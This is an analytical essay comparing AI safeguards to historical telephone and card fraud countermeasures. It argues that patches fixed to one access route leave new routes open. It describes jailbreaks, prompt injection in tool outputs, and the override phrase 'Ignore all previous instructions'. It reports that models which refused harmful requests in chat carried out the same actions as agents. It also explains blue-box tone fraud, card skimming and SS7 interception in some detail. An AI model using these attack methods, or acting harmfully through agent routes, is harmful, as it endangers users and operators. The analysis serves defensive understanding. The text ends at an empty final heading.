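# AI safeguards added after abuse and the access routes they miss: lessons from telephone fraud, card fraud and email spam

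## The claim, and the terms it needs

AI safeguards are controls meant to stop people from using an AI system harmfully, or to stop the system itself from acting harmfully. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to build a weapon, or a filter may block an answer before the user sees it. Developers have added many of these controls after someone misused a product, at the point where the misuse occurred. Telephone companies, card issuers and email providers often did the same, and abuse returned through access routes that the last fix had not covered.

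The claim is that AI safeguards share this weakness, and that it develops in a specific order. Abuse appears on one access route (a way of reaching a system or making it act, such as a phone line, an online checkout or an image upload), and the operator adds a safeguard to that route. The system then gains another route, where abuse succeeds more often than on the old one until the operator makes the next repair.

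AI systems easily gain new access routes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of access to a model. At a low level, people can use the model only inside a particular app. At successively higher levels, they can send it requests from their own code, retrain it for their own purposes, and download its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to run it on their own machines. New kinds of input also add routes. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a model can process pictures and sound, an attacker can hide instructions in an image or audio file.

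### The AI terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text by predicting which words come next. Developers then fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In refusal training, those examples pair harmful requests with the responses the developer wants, so the model learns to decline. A classifier is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

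A tool is an outside program that a language model can operate, such as a browser, a database or an email account. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The agent issues a command, the tool returns text such as a web page or a list of messages, and the model reads that text along with the rest of its input before choosing its next action.

That returned text is where one of the two main attacks gets in. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, separate the two by who controls the input. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, and writes a request designed to get past the safeguards; the model does enough if it declines. In a prompt injection the user is innocent and somebody else has planted instructions in material the model reads, which the model then follows. An agent that simply stopped work would defeat the injection, but the user's task would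 go undone. It has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the page around it. (Many writers on security stretch "prompt injection" to cover both attacks.)

A patch is a repair made after a failure to fix that particular failure. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes patching as a standing routine in which a small classifier labels live conversations as harmful or harmless. A second system monitors the classifier and produces an updated version whenever it confirms a new form of jailbreak or an uncovered category of harm. A class-level fix is a design change that stops a whole attack family, meaning all the attacks that work for the same reason, including those nobody has seen yet. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ordinary software. Programs in the language C can write past the end of a block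 of memory, and attackers have exploited such errors for decades. Languages such as Rust and Python prevent nearly all of these errors.

A large number of patches can look like a class-level fix. In one experiment, He and colleagues ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, then retrained one version of the model on each tool's successful attacks. PISmith had found many more of them, 7,132 against 4,282 according to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026). Yet the version trained on PISmith's attacks was weaker. The worst of three unfamiliar attacks hijacked it on 19 of 40 test tasks, compared with 11 for the other version. Forty tasks is a small test, and the researchers had picked ones that simple attacks already broke. Still, the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. They offer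 the plausible explanation that both tools kept rewording a few tricks, so thousands of examples may have repaired very few weaknesses.

### What would count for and against the claim

The claim requires safeguards to miss more abuse on some access routes than on others. The fact that no safeguard is perfect doesn't show whether this is true. A control that let through one harmful request in twenty on every route would be imperfect, but it would also refute the claim.

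*GuardrailAgent* (2026) notes that classifiers learn from limited data and that safety instructions stay fixed after release, so both handle new jailbreak techniques poorly. This is a separate problem from the one in the claim, because a new technique can work on a route that has existed since the first day. If every new wording counted as a new route, the claim could never be proved false, since any successful attack would confirm it. The list of routes therefore has to be set before attacks are examined, and it should contain things an operator knowingly adds, such as an upload button, a tool connection or a fine-tuning service.

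Once the list is fixed, a tester can send the same harmful requests through the old and new routes, with equal effort, before anyone repairs the new one, and record the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what they wanted. The tester also needs the rate without any safeguard, because a new route may be easier to attack for reasons unrelated to where the safeguard sits. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 80 of 100 requests succeed by either route without a safeguard, and that a safeguard fitted to typed text cuts the typed successes to 8. If the same requests inside images also fall to about 8 successes, the safeguard has carried over and the claim is wrong for that case. If they fall only to 60, the safeguard removes 90% of the abuse on the typed route and 25% on the image route, as the claim predicts. Repairing the image route should then shrink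 the gap. If it doesn't, the problem is more fundamental than a safeguard in the wrong place.

Results already exist on both sides of the claim. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment that is about the clearest example of it: models that usually refused harmful requests in plain conversation often carried out the same actions when they ran as agents, with no jailbreak.

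*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) offers evidence against this. It describes a defence, ReDiR, that was prepared on 55 tasks with a single tool, a file system, and then tested without further adjustment on eight other tools, including a command line, a database and a shopping site. Attacks on unmodified agents succeeded between 41.0% and 63.4% of the time overall, depending on the model. With ReDiR, the rate never passed 13.3% on any of the eight, and the overall rate stayed close to the file-system figure. MAGE, a rival defence prepared in the same way, still let through 15.9% to 33.6% of attacks, so how well protection transfers to new tools seems to depend a good deal on the safeguard. However, ReDiR's designers ran the comparison, and moving from one tool to another is a smaller change than moving from conversation to tools.

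*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) adds a counterexample. Agents trained to respect one overall limit on what they had permission to do also committed fewer violations when each account had its own limit. The evidence is weaker here because the rule changed while the access route stayed the same.

These results refute the claim that safeguards always fail on new routes, but not the weaker claim that they tend to. Strong evidence against the weaker claim would be a series of new routes, chosen before anyone knew the outcome, on which old safeguards worked about as well as before. A fall in the overall rate of successful attacks would not be strong evidence against it, because attacks can succeed less often on every route while the newest route remains the worst. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records that prompt injections succeeded less often over time,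 which is compatible with the tendency existing or not.

### Who has made the argument

The comparison with older technology draws heavily on the security writer Bruce Schneier's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), which likens prompt injection to fraud on the old telephone network. That network carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices until engineers separated the two. A language model similarly receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of a stranger's email as one stream. Schneier argued that nobody can separate instructions from data in a language model, because its usefulness depends on the data it reads changing what it does. Individual attacks are easy to prevent once people know about them, but there is an endless supply of new ones, so he expected piecemeal defences.

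In 2026, Schneier and Raghavan argued in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* that AI companies can block particular techniques but that general safeguards are impossible with today's models. They call the problem unsolvable in one paragraph, then concede in the next that nobody knows whether a model immune to prompt injection is possible. The concession is better supported. In June of that year, a researcher at OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, still described prompt injection as an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

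Schneier's argument explains why an attack family outlives its patches, but not why a new route should be worse than an old one, since a flaw that every route shares should leave them all equally exposed. New routes are worse only if patches work where developers put them and fail to carry over. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) summarises a mechanism for this, called mismatched generalisation, from a 2023 analysis by Wei and colleagues. A model learns its general abilities from an enormous range of material and can apply them in unfamiliar settings. It learns safety from a much smaller set of examples and may pick up little more than the patterns in them. When a harmful request arrives in a new kind of input, the model may well understand it without recognising it as one to refuse.

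More examples might not fix this. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) uses theory and experiments to suggest that the link between a task and its *safe* execution can be inherently more complex than the link between the task and its execution alone. An agent could then learn to do new tasks competently before it learned to do them safely, even with good training methods.

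Williams-King and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, make this criticism of safety fine-tuning in particular. Their January 2025 position paper describes a cat-and-mouse game in which developers patch the specific mechanism of each attack and leave similar ones open. They give two main reasons. First, attacks are easy (bloggers maintain working lists of them), while defences take real effort. Second, fine-tuning adds security late, to a model that can already act on far more inputs than the fine-tuning can cover. In one of their examples, a model refused a dubious question in English and again in Japanese, but answered when the Japanese version asked for a reply in English. They suggest that the safety examples may have covered each language separately but never the two together.

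*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* forecast that attackers would keep winning until developers adopted more principled defences. Later results are more favourable to retraining. Researchers rewarded their attack tool for finding new kinds of trick, then retrained agents on the more varied collection. On a standard set of simulated office tasks, ready-made injections then succeeded less than half a percent of the time on average, while attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries broke at most 10% of the known weak spots. The models were small and 10% is still significant, but attackers failed against most of the known weak spots. These results came from better-chosen patches, without any change in how a model reads its input.

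The third statement of the case, *R2AI*, a position paper of September 2025 by Sun, Wang and colleagues, describes safeguards that developers add after training as "brittle and reactive". *R2AI* argues that safety should develop along with a system's abilities, and offers a short proof that this could work. Let $M$ be the set of conditions under which a system counts as safe, and $A_t$ the system at step $t$. Assume that some starting version is safe, $A_{t_0} \in M$, and that every upgrade preserves safety, so that $A_t \in M$ implies $A_{t+1} \in M$. Then all later versions are safe, by induction. The proof is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the second assumption, and if the claim is right, adding an access route is just the sort of upgrade for which that assumption fails. The proposed design also still relies on patching, because its first line of defence is a fast filter that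 engineers retrain whenever a new threat appears.

### The trouble with arguing from history

Telephone fraud, card fraud and email spam are well known partly because the abuse kept coming back. People rarely write about a hole that was closed once and never reopened. Anyone who gathers precedents from memory will therefore collect a disproportionate number of recurrences and overestimate how often patches fail. Schneier's own remark that single attacks are easy to prevent once discovered implies that many repairs have succeeded.

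Whether a patch worked also depends on what one counts. According to Williams-King and colleagues, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override a developer's instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. In July 2024 OpenAI introduced training that taught its models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's. This can count as a success if one counts phrases, but it is a failure if one counts attack families, because other jailbreaks continued to exploit the same confusion between the two sources of instruction.

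*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* observes that most work on new jailbreaks contributes a method of attack, and few authors release a test set that others could use to check whether a later safeguard stops it. As a result, successful attacks are easier to find in the AI research literature than fixes that lasted.

The histories of telephone fraud, card fraud and email spam are good evidence of how a repair on one route can leave another open and, where the cycle ended, of what ended it, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Estimating that would require a count that included unremarkable successes, and a rule for classifying patches that worked for a while and then stopped working. Dark Reading's *Lessons From Fighting Cybercrime* (2009), which reviewed the fight against spam, argued that a reactive fix can achieve its purpose before countermeasures make it obsolete. On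 that view, a patch that held abuse down for five years counts as a success.

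## Telephone fraud and the separation of signals from speech

Schneier compared language models with the American long-distance telephone network of the mid-twentieth century. AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, ran most of that network. Their exchanges controlled one another with audible tones sent over the same circuits as callers' voices, a method called in-band signalling. A caller who could produce the tones could therefore operate the switches, and from the 1960s many people did so to avoid paying for calls.

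### A long-distance call in the 1960s

A trunk is a line between two exchanges. While a long-distance trunk was free, each end sent the other a steady tone of 2,600 hertz (cycles per second), a high whistling note. Breen and Dahlbom (1960), in *Signaling Systems for Control of Telephone Switching*, describe how the equipment set up a call by switching these two tones off and on:

| Stage of the call | 2,600 Hz from the caller's end | 2,600 Hz from the far end |
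|---|---|---|
| Trunk is free | on | on |
| Caller's end takes the trunk | off | on |
| Far end is not yet ready for the number | off | off |
| Far end is ready | off | on |
| Number goes through, far telephone rings | off | on |
| Someone answers and the two people talk | off | off |
| Both hang up | on | on |

Exchanges sent the telephone number as short bursts of sound, each made of two tones played together. Five tones (700, 900, 1,100, 1,300 and 1,500 hertz) make ten pairs, $\binom{5}{2} = 10$, so each digit had its own pair. The digit 5, for instance, was 900 with 1,300. Telephone World's *Telephone Signaling System Technologies* lists a sixth tone, 1,700 hertz, in the pairs that marked the beginning and end of the number. The receiving exchange rejected any burst that did not contain exactly two tones. This check caught errors on the line but did not stop someone who deliberately sent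 the right pair.

Billing relied on the same signals. Exploding the Phone's *Extra Goodies*, a set of chapters cut from Phil Lapsley's history of telephone hacking, describes the automatic billing system that Bell introduced in 1948. A machine punched three entries for each call into a paper tape. The first recorded the time, the two telephone numbers and the trunk, the second recorded when someone answered, and the third recorded when the call ended. The system therefore charged for the number dialled at the start, and only if an answer signal came back.

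Bell's engineers knew that signals could travel separately from speech. Dahlbom, who co-wrote the 1960 paper, later wrote a history of the subject with his colleague Ryan. *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (Dahlbom and Ryan, 1978) describes a system between New York and Philadelphia that carried the signals for 30 trunks on one telegraph circuit. It went on trial in 1922 and ran through the 1940s, but few other routes had enough trunks to justify the expense.

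In-band signalling was cheaper. It needed no extra bandwidth, the amplifiers that boosted voices also boosted the signals, and if a signal got through, speech would too. Some lines used a separate tone of 3,700 hertz, just above the voice channel. But as late as 1960, Bell was still extending the in-band design that fraudsters would exploit. Breen and Dahlbom report that the company had designed new in-band equipment for short-distance lines, partly because engineers could swap in-band circuits more easily when one failed.

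The designers protected the signals only against accidental imitation. Weaver and Newell (1954), in *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling*, chose 2,600 hertz because speech seldom imitates a tone that high. They added a "guard" circuit, which measured the sound at other frequencies and used it to oppose the signal. Speech contains many frequencies at once, so the guard usually kept it from triggering the receiver. A pure 2,600-hertz tone has almost no sound at other frequencies for the guard to measure, and 50 milliseconds of it were enough to operate the receiver during a conversation.

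In one series of observations, Weaver and Newell counted 69 false signals. Speech caused 48 of them, and adults whistling caused two. The engineers listed the whistles as a source of error, but their design did not deal with deliberate whistling.

### Blue boxes

The blue box was a small device that played the telephone network's tones, named after the colour of the first one investigators found, in 1961. *The great blue box phone frauds* (Flory, 1990) explains how it worked. The caller reached a long-distance trunk by dialling a free or very cheap number, such as directory assistance, and then used the box to play a 2,600 hertz tone. The equipment at the far end of the trunk responded as if the call were over and waited for a new one, but the local exchange kept the line connected because the caller had not hung up.

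When the 2,600 hertz tone stopped, the far end responded as if an exchange had taken the trunk. The caller could then use the digit pairs to dial any number in the world that the network could reach, while the billing tape still showed the original free call. The exchange had received valid commands and could not tell where on the line they came from, so the fraud worked without any equipment failing.

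Other devices also let callers avoid charges. *Captain Crunch's secrets, or beating the phone system*, a 1978 New York Times report by Kleinfield, describes black boxes, which people attached to their own telephones to suppress the signal that someone had answered, making incoming calls free for the caller. Red boxes imitated the sounds of coins dropping into a pay phone. All three devices falsified signals that the billing system relied on, but they did so at different places, so a repair to the trunks would not necessarily prevent fraud at a pay phone.

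Breen and Dahlbom's paper may have helped people build boxes, but they did not need it, because AT&T's customers could hear the signalling tones during calls. History of Information repeats the common remark that this Bell paper "gave away the keys to the kingdom", but in *Their only crime was curiosity*, an interview about his book, Lapsley traces the hobby to at least 1955. In December 1960, according to another of the chapters in Exploding the Phone's *Extra Goodies*, two high-school students heard the tones during calls and worked out the 2,600-hertz signal for themselves. By 1971, when Esquire ran the article that Slate's *Secrets of the Little Blue Box* (2011) reprints, hobbyists were matching the tones to notes on a home organ and taping them.

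### Filters, sampling, secrecy and prosecution

A filter that removed 2,600 hertz from the caller's side of the line would have stopped a blue box at its first step. Breen and Dahlbom describe a similar filter that kept customers from hearing the far end's tone, which stayed on throughout calls that carried no charge, such as those to the repair service. The filter also made the sound slightly worse, which they thought acceptable on such calls. Filtering every long-distance call would have required more equipment and slightly reduced sound quality for everybody, and it would not have stopped black boxes, which needed no tone.

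AT&T's big early effort was to measure the fraud. In 1962 it began a secret programme called Greenstar, which monitored long-distance calls for signs of fraud. According to Lapsley, the programme eventually tapped some 33 million calls and recorded 1.5 million of them, or about one in 22. He said in the interview that the company wanted to know whether the abuse was common enough to justify spending a billion dollars on the network, or whether only 20 people in the world knew the trick.

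Greenstar produced statistics and some prosecutions, but it did not fix the vulnerability. Its managers told Lapsley that they kept it secret because publicity would have helped callers evade the monitoring or distorted the statistics. They also maintained that it was legal. The monitoring stayed secret for 13 years, until congressional hearings revealed it to the public in 1975. During that time, the tones became common knowledge.

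Investigators could also look for odd patterns in billing records. Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991) reprints testimony from Las Vegas, where the local telephone company searched its printouts for long calls to free numbers. The company's lawyer remarked that nobody talks to an airline's information desk for half an hour. The company then attached a recorder to a suspect's line to confirm that a device was in use.

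Between April and October 1973 the company gave the FBI about 32 telephone numbers. Five cases led to indictments, and federal prosecutors declined seven more. Federal law did not forbid owning a blue box, so agents had to show that a particular person had used one. In Las Vegas they waited in the field with a search warrant until a colleague at the FBI office radioed that the telephone company had phoned to report a fraudulent call in progress. The agent who ran these cases had spent ten years in Chicago and thought the method would be almost impossible in a tall apartment block there.

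Enforcement improved. *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article by Gum and Oxford in the Bell System's own magazine, reports that the company counted 160 arrests of people with boxes in 1976 and 144 convictions. By 1978, according to Kleinfield, computers scanned much of the network and printed the number of a suspect's telephone almost at once. But the scanning rarely led to people who used pay phones and kept their calls short, and it did nothing about callers who gave the operator somebody else's card number.

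A phone hacker interviewed in the same issue as Gum and Oxford's article said that AT&T already had equipment that could make 95 to 98% of blue boxes useless but preferred to spend its money on security staff. He offered no evidence for the figure, but the company's own numbers show why it might have put off an expensive repair.

According to Gum and Oxford, long-distance fraud cost the Bell System about $27 million a year. The company could prove that electronic devices accounted for about $1 million of this, though the true amount might have been many times greater. Kleinfield compared the $27 million with long-distance revenue of $18 billion, of which it was 0.15%. At that rate, a $1 billion repair that ended all long-distance fraud would have taken about 37 years to pay for itself.

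AT&T argued that losses would grow to hundreds of millions of dollars a year if it stopped pursuing offenders. At $200 million a year, the $1 billion repair would pay for itself in five years. Nobody could test AT&T's prediction without letting the fraud grow, and the repair figure was a very round number. Still, based on the losses AT&T could measure, arresting people was probably cheaper than the repair.

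### Moving the signals to another channel

Common-channel signalling moves the control signals off the voice circuit. The computers that run two exchanges send each other messages over a data link, and one link serves many trunks. A caller can still play 2,600 hertz into the telephone, but the exchange at the other end no longer has a receiver on that circuit that acts on the tone. The fix therefore works against the whole class of forged tones on trunks, whether they come from a whistle, a toy, an organ or a device not yet invented.

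Bell made its first such link in May 1976, between exchanges in Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago. In their overview of the project, Ritchie and Menard give four faults of the old system:

- It was slow. A call that crossed several trunks could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect, mostly because of signalling.
- It could carry few kinds of signal, which ruled out many new services.
- It was open to interference and fraud.
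- It needed fairly complex equipment at both ends of every voice channel.

Fraud takes up part of one sentence in that list. In their opening summary to *Stored Program Controlled Network*, Andrews and Martersteck (1982) credit the new signalling with faster, cheaper and more reliable connections and more flexible control of calls, and don't mention fraud. The engineers who wrote the journal were proud of a new product and may not have wanted to dwell on crime, but the evidence on cost supports their account. Flory says that Bell had rejected common-channel signalling in the 1950s as too expensive and difficult. It became practical once computers ran the exchanges, because the computers could share a data link and Bell could stop buying signalling equipment for each line. Blue boxes strengthened the case for the new signalling, which rested mostly on cost and performance.

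The timing of the new signalling therefore depended more on when exchanges were replaced than on the level of fraud. Ritchie and Menard expected it to cover about 80% of trunks between long-distance exchanges by 1985. *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling 4A Toll Crossbar Application* describes a plan to refit about half of the exchanges of one widespread older type, while newer electronic exchanges gradually replaced that whole generation.

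A blue box still worked wherever the old trunks remained, including on international circuits. Dahlbom and Ryan wrote in 1978 that all undersea telephone cables and satellite circuits used System No. 5, a standard that sent signals in-band at 2,400 and 2,600 hertz. Inside the United States and Canada, Telephone World dates the last limited use of tone signalling to the early 2000s. The fix therefore arrived 15 years after the discovery of the first blue box and took roughly another 25 to reach the whole network.

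Even after separate signalling links were installed between exchanges, they did not remove the coin sounds that a red box imitated, because those sounds travelled from the pay phone over the caller's own line.

### Cards, company switchboards and mobile phones

Telephone fraud had never depended on tones alone. A customer could charge a call to a telephone credit card by giving its number, or ask the operator to bill a third party, and neither method required special equipment. Kleinfield reports that in late 1976 more than a hundred inmates of one federal jail were caught after using these two methods to make $100,000 worth of calls from its pay phones, at roughly 200 calls a day.

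By the 1990s the main routes had changed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Telephone Companies Speed Up Fraud Detection* reported in March 1994 that the Secret Service put all American telephone fraud at between $2.5 billion and $5 billion a year. The largest share came through companies' private switchboards. Many of these let employees dial in from outside, enter a code and make calls at the firm's expense. Criminals stole or guessed the codes and sold the calls. Verizon's *First Anniversary Of Alliance To Outfox Phone Fraud Is Celebrated With Addition* put businesses' losses through switchboards and similar equipment at $1.5 billion for 1996, though the companies behind the announcement sold fraud detection.

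Cloned mobile phones came next in the Secret Service's ranking. Early mobile phones identified themselves by broadcasting a serial number and a telephone number, which a thief with a radio receiver could pick up and copy into another phone. The network then billed the original owner for calls made on the copy. Some estimates put this fraud at $100 million to $300 million a year.

Telephone companies responded to abuse on each route. AT&T spotted one stolen card within two days, after $350 of calls from Lebanon. A Secret Service agent told the Monitor that losses per card were falling and that criminals were moving on to more sophisticated techniques. That would be displacement, in which abuse moves from a protected route to an unprotected one.

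The figures alone cannot establish this. The $27 million for 1977 counted losses that one company knew about, while the 1994 estimate covered a much larger industry with several long-distance carriers and a new mobile business. Card fraud was also well established while blue boxes still worked, so blue-box users switching methods cannot fully explain it. The record does show that each new way of making a call brought its own way of charging the call to someone else, and that separating the trunk signals from speech protected none of these new calling methods.

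Changing the phones that fraudsters used could work very well at a single site. Police had failed to stop a busy trade in fraudulent calls at the Port Authority Bus Terminal in New York. Its managers ended the trade, as part of a wider campaign against crime there, by removing some pay phones, restricting access to others outside rush hours, blocking international dialling and disabling the keypads so that nobody could enter a code for a company's switchboard. These changes protected only the terminal, because the switchboards still accepted stolen codes from any other telephone.

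### Signalling System 7 and the firms that could join it

Signalling System 7 (SS7), the next version of common-channel signalling, spread through most of the world's telephone networks from the 1980s. It kept callers away from the control signals but gave exchanges no reliable way to check whether a message from another network was legitimate. An exchange generally acted on any correctly formed message that arrived over the signalling network.

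When the designers were working, national monopolies and a few large private carriers ran the telephone networks. These companies knew one another and had contracts with each other, and outsiders had no practical way to connect. Authenticating every message would have added cost and complexity to guard against a threat that hardly existed then.

A false message could do much more once there were mobile phones. When a subscriber travels abroad, the foreign network has to send the phone's location to the home network so that calls and texts can reach it. Other messages let one network request a subscriber's location from another. Any network that can send these messages can also misuse them.

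Meanwhile governments opened telephone markets to competition, and the number of firms with a connection grew enormously. Some operators also rented their signalling addresses to other companies, such as firms that send text messages in bulk, and a surveillance company could rent one too.

In December 2014 the German researchers Tobias Engel and Karsten Nohl showed, in separate talks at a Hamburg hacker conference, how someone with SS7 access could locate phones and intercept calls and texts. Thieves used the method against banks in Germany in January 2017. After obtaining customers' online banking passwords by other means, they redirected the texts containing the banks' one-time codes and used the codes to approve transfers. The banks had added the codes as a safeguard against stolen passwords, but they gave no protection against thieves who could also intercept the texts.

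The class-level fix of the 1970s held in the sense that customers' tones never regained control of the trunks. SS7 abuse belongs to a different family of attacks, in which the attacker is another party on the signalling network. But the fix had depended on keeping untrusted people off the control channel, and the industry later let many more people onto it without adding a check. This case supports the wider claim about new access routes better than the card and switchboard cases do, because the new connections weakened the boundary the fix relied on.

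Operators have since installed firewalls for signalling messages. A firewall can reject an implausible request, such as one from a foreign network that places a subscriber there a minute after their phone was active at home. False requests are harder to detect when the subscriber really is abroad, and each operator has to install and maintain its own firewall. Fourth-generation mobile networks moved much of their signalling to a newer protocol, Diameter, which has many of the same weaknesses. Fifth-generation networks add cryptographic protection between operators, but older networks and their connections remain in use.

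Regulators were still working on the problem in 2025. In 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked carriers what they had done to stop location tracking through SS7 and Diameter. In April 2025, the British regulator, Ofcom, banned operators from renting out their signalling addresses. The ban applied immediately to new agreements and gave most existing ones until April 2026 to end. It limits who can send messages from addresses under British control, but does not change how SS7 handles a message once it arrives.

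### Proving who is calling

The number shown on a ringing phone is also part of the signalling, and the caller's side of the network supplies it. Internet calling let almost anyone cheaply supply a false number, so a scammer could appear to be calling from a bank or from the victim's own neighbourhood.

The American remedy is a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The company where a call starts attaches a cryptographic signature to indicate whether it knows the customer and whether the customer has a right to use the number. The company that delivers the call checks the signature. Congress called for the system in a 2019 law, and the FCC required large carriers to have it working on the internet-based parts of their networks by the end of June 2021.

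The signature does not show whether the caller is honest. A fraudster who rents a real number can get a valid signature for it, and a careless or dishonest company can vouch for customers it has not checked. The signature is also lost when a call crosses older equipment that cannot carry it. In April 2025, nearly four years after the first deadline, the FCC proposed rules that would make carriers authenticate calls on those older networks.

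## Card fraud before and after the chip

Payment cards had much the same weakness as the old telephone trunks, because anyone who could record the signal could play it back. On a card, the signal was the account number, expiry date and short check code stored on the magnetic stripe on the back. A shop's terminal read exactly the same data at every payment.

A criminal could copy a card by reading its data with a small device called a skimmer and writing the data onto a blank card with cheap equipment. The bank received the same data from the copy as from the original, so it could not tell them apart.

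### Signatures, security codes and addresses

Card companies added checks for particular situations. In a shop, the cashier compared the customer's signature with the one on the back of the card. This gave some protection against a thief using a stolen card, but a counterfeiter could sign the copy himself. The signature check was no use at cash machines and petrol pumps, where nobody was watching, or for telephone orders.

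An order by telephone, post or internet needed only the details on the face of the card. Card companies therefore printed a security code of three or four digits on the card and left it off the stripe, so someone who had skimmed the stripe could not order from a seller who asked for the code. The stripe had its own check code, which did not appear on the face of the card. This prevented anyone who had only copied down the printed number from making a working stripe.

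The address match also covered remote orders. The seller asked for the customer's billing address, and the bank compared it with the one on file. A thief with only the card details would fail this check, but customers typed their address and security code into websites that asked for them. None of these details changed between payments, so a fake shop could collect everything needed for another purchase.

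### A code that works once

The chip card replaced the fixed data with a code calculated for each payment. Most countries use a standard called EMV, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, the companies that developed it. Each chip contains a secret key that the bank can also work out, and a counter that goes up by one with every payment. The chip combines the key, the counter, the amount and a random number from the terminal to produce the code. The bank does the same calculation and approves the payment only if the codes match.

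A toy version shows why a stolen code is useless. Suppose the key is 7,391 and the rule is to multiply it by the counter, add the amount in pence and keep the last four digits:

| Payment | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 41st payment, £25.00 | 7,391 × 41 + 2,500 = 305,531 | 5531 |
| Same payment, altered to £90.00 | 7,391 × 41 + 9,000 = 312,031 | 2031 |
| 42nd payment, £25.00 | 7,391 × 42 + 2,500 = 312,922 | 2922 |

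A thief who records the code 5531 cannot use it for a larger amount, or for the next payment even if the amount is the same. This toy rule would be easy to break because anyone who knew the amount could subtract it and start working out the key. Real chips use a cipher, which makes it impractical to recover the key from the codes.

The chip did not protect online purchases. A website could not read it, so the customer typed in the card number, expiry date and security code, which were the same every time. A criminal who stole those details could use them at any online shop that asked for nothing more.

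The chip also proves only that the card is genuine, so a thief can still use a stolen card. Many countries therefore required a PIN as well. The United States mostly did not, and its card networks stopped requiring signatures in 2018.

### Terminals that still accepted the stripe

Banks left the stripe on chip cards so that customers could pay where terminals had no chip reader. Criminals could therefore still copy the stripe and use the copy at an old terminal. They could also put a deliberately damaged chip on a counterfeit card. A newer terminal would fail to read the chip and might accept the stripe instead, which the industry calls a fallback transaction.

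The result is visible in American debit card figures from the Kansas City Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank. It calculated fraud as a share of spending, which this section gives in cents per $100 or the equivalent in other currencies. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, which traditionally relied on signatures, counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017. By 2021 it was back up to 9.1 cents, although most payments by then used the chip. On networks that traditionally required a PIN, counterfeit fraud rose from 3.2 to 4.4 cents and then fell to 1.7. The rate in France and Australia in 2021 was about 0.1 cents.

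The bank suggests that skimming may explain part of the American rise. Losses from lost or stolen cards also grew on the signature networks, from 1.6 cents in 2015 to 4.5 cents in 2021, and the lack of a PIN is a likely cause of that increase.

After a country replaced its own terminals, the security of its cards still depended on terminals abroad. According to the *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) from OSMP, France's official observatory of payment security, fraud on French cards used in person in 2025 was 0.8 cents per €100 in France and 14.1 cents outside Europe. OSMP attributes the higher rate to weaker technology abroad, including magnetic-stripe readers.

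### Making the party without a chip pay

American card networks gave shops a financial reason to replace their terminals. They announced in 2011 and 2012 that liability for in-person fraud would change on 1 October 2015. Until then, the bank that issued the card generally bore the loss. Afterwards, the shop paid if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop had no terminal to read it. The bank still paid if both had adopted chip technology or neither had. Petrol stations had until October 2020.

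This liability shift spread the equipment. The share of in-person debit and credit card payments in which both the card and the terminal used chip technology rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022.

The chip was less effective at reducing fraud on the signature networks. In-person debit fraud there rose from 10.1 cents per $100 in 2017 to 14.9 cents in 2021. By then, shops were losing 7.9 cents per $100 and banks 4.3 cents, as much of the cost had moved from banks to shops. However, banks were still generally liable for fallback transactions and could have reduced those losses by refusing more of these transactions.

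### Britain, France and Australia after the chip

Many people in the industry expected criminals to move online once chips had made counterfeiting harder. The rise in online losses is consistent with this, but online shopping was also growing quickly, and more spending produces more fraud even if criminals change nothing. Measuring fraud as a share of spending helps to separate the two effects.

King's study for the Atlanta Fed, *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (2019), looked at three countries that had adopted chip cards before the United States. In Britain, card fraud losses rose by 55% between 2010 and 2017, from £365.2 million to £566.0 million, but losses per £100 spent fell slightly, from 7.4p to 7.0p. These figures imply that card spending grew by about 64%, which is more than enough to explain the larger losses.

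The British comparison starts after the country switched to chips, so it misses any jump during the switch. In a companion briefing on online fraud, the Kansas City Fed reports that the *rate* of remote card fraud rose significantly in many countries immediately after they introduced chips in the 2000s. Growth in online shopping would not by itself raise that rate, so this is better evidence of displacement than any rise in total losses.

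Australia's card fraud losses rose from A$204 million in 2010 to A$561 million in 2017, and its fraud rate nearly doubled, from 3.8 to 7.5 cents per A$100. If the rate had stayed the same, losses would have grown with spending to only about A$284 million, so the higher rate accounts for more than three-quarters of the increase. Displacement is one possible cause of the higher rate, and remote fraud rose sharply in 2014, just after the country's liability shifts. But people were also doing more of their spending online, where fraud was already more common, and this would raise the overall rate even if the online rate stayed the same.

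In Australia, fraud also moved between in-person routes, from shops to cash machines. Shops had a financial reason to install chip terminals from 2013 or 2014, but cash machine operators had until the end of 2016 to upgrade. Counterfeit fraud rose before then because criminals could still use copied cards at cash machines, and it fell sharply in 2017.

France differs because all its banks were issuing chip cards by 1994, before online shopping was common, so criminals had no large online route to move to. That route came later and the chip did not protect it, which is the sequence that the claim about AI safeguards describes. In 2015, remote fraud on French cards was 36.4 cents per €100, many times the in-person rate.

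### The United States after 2015

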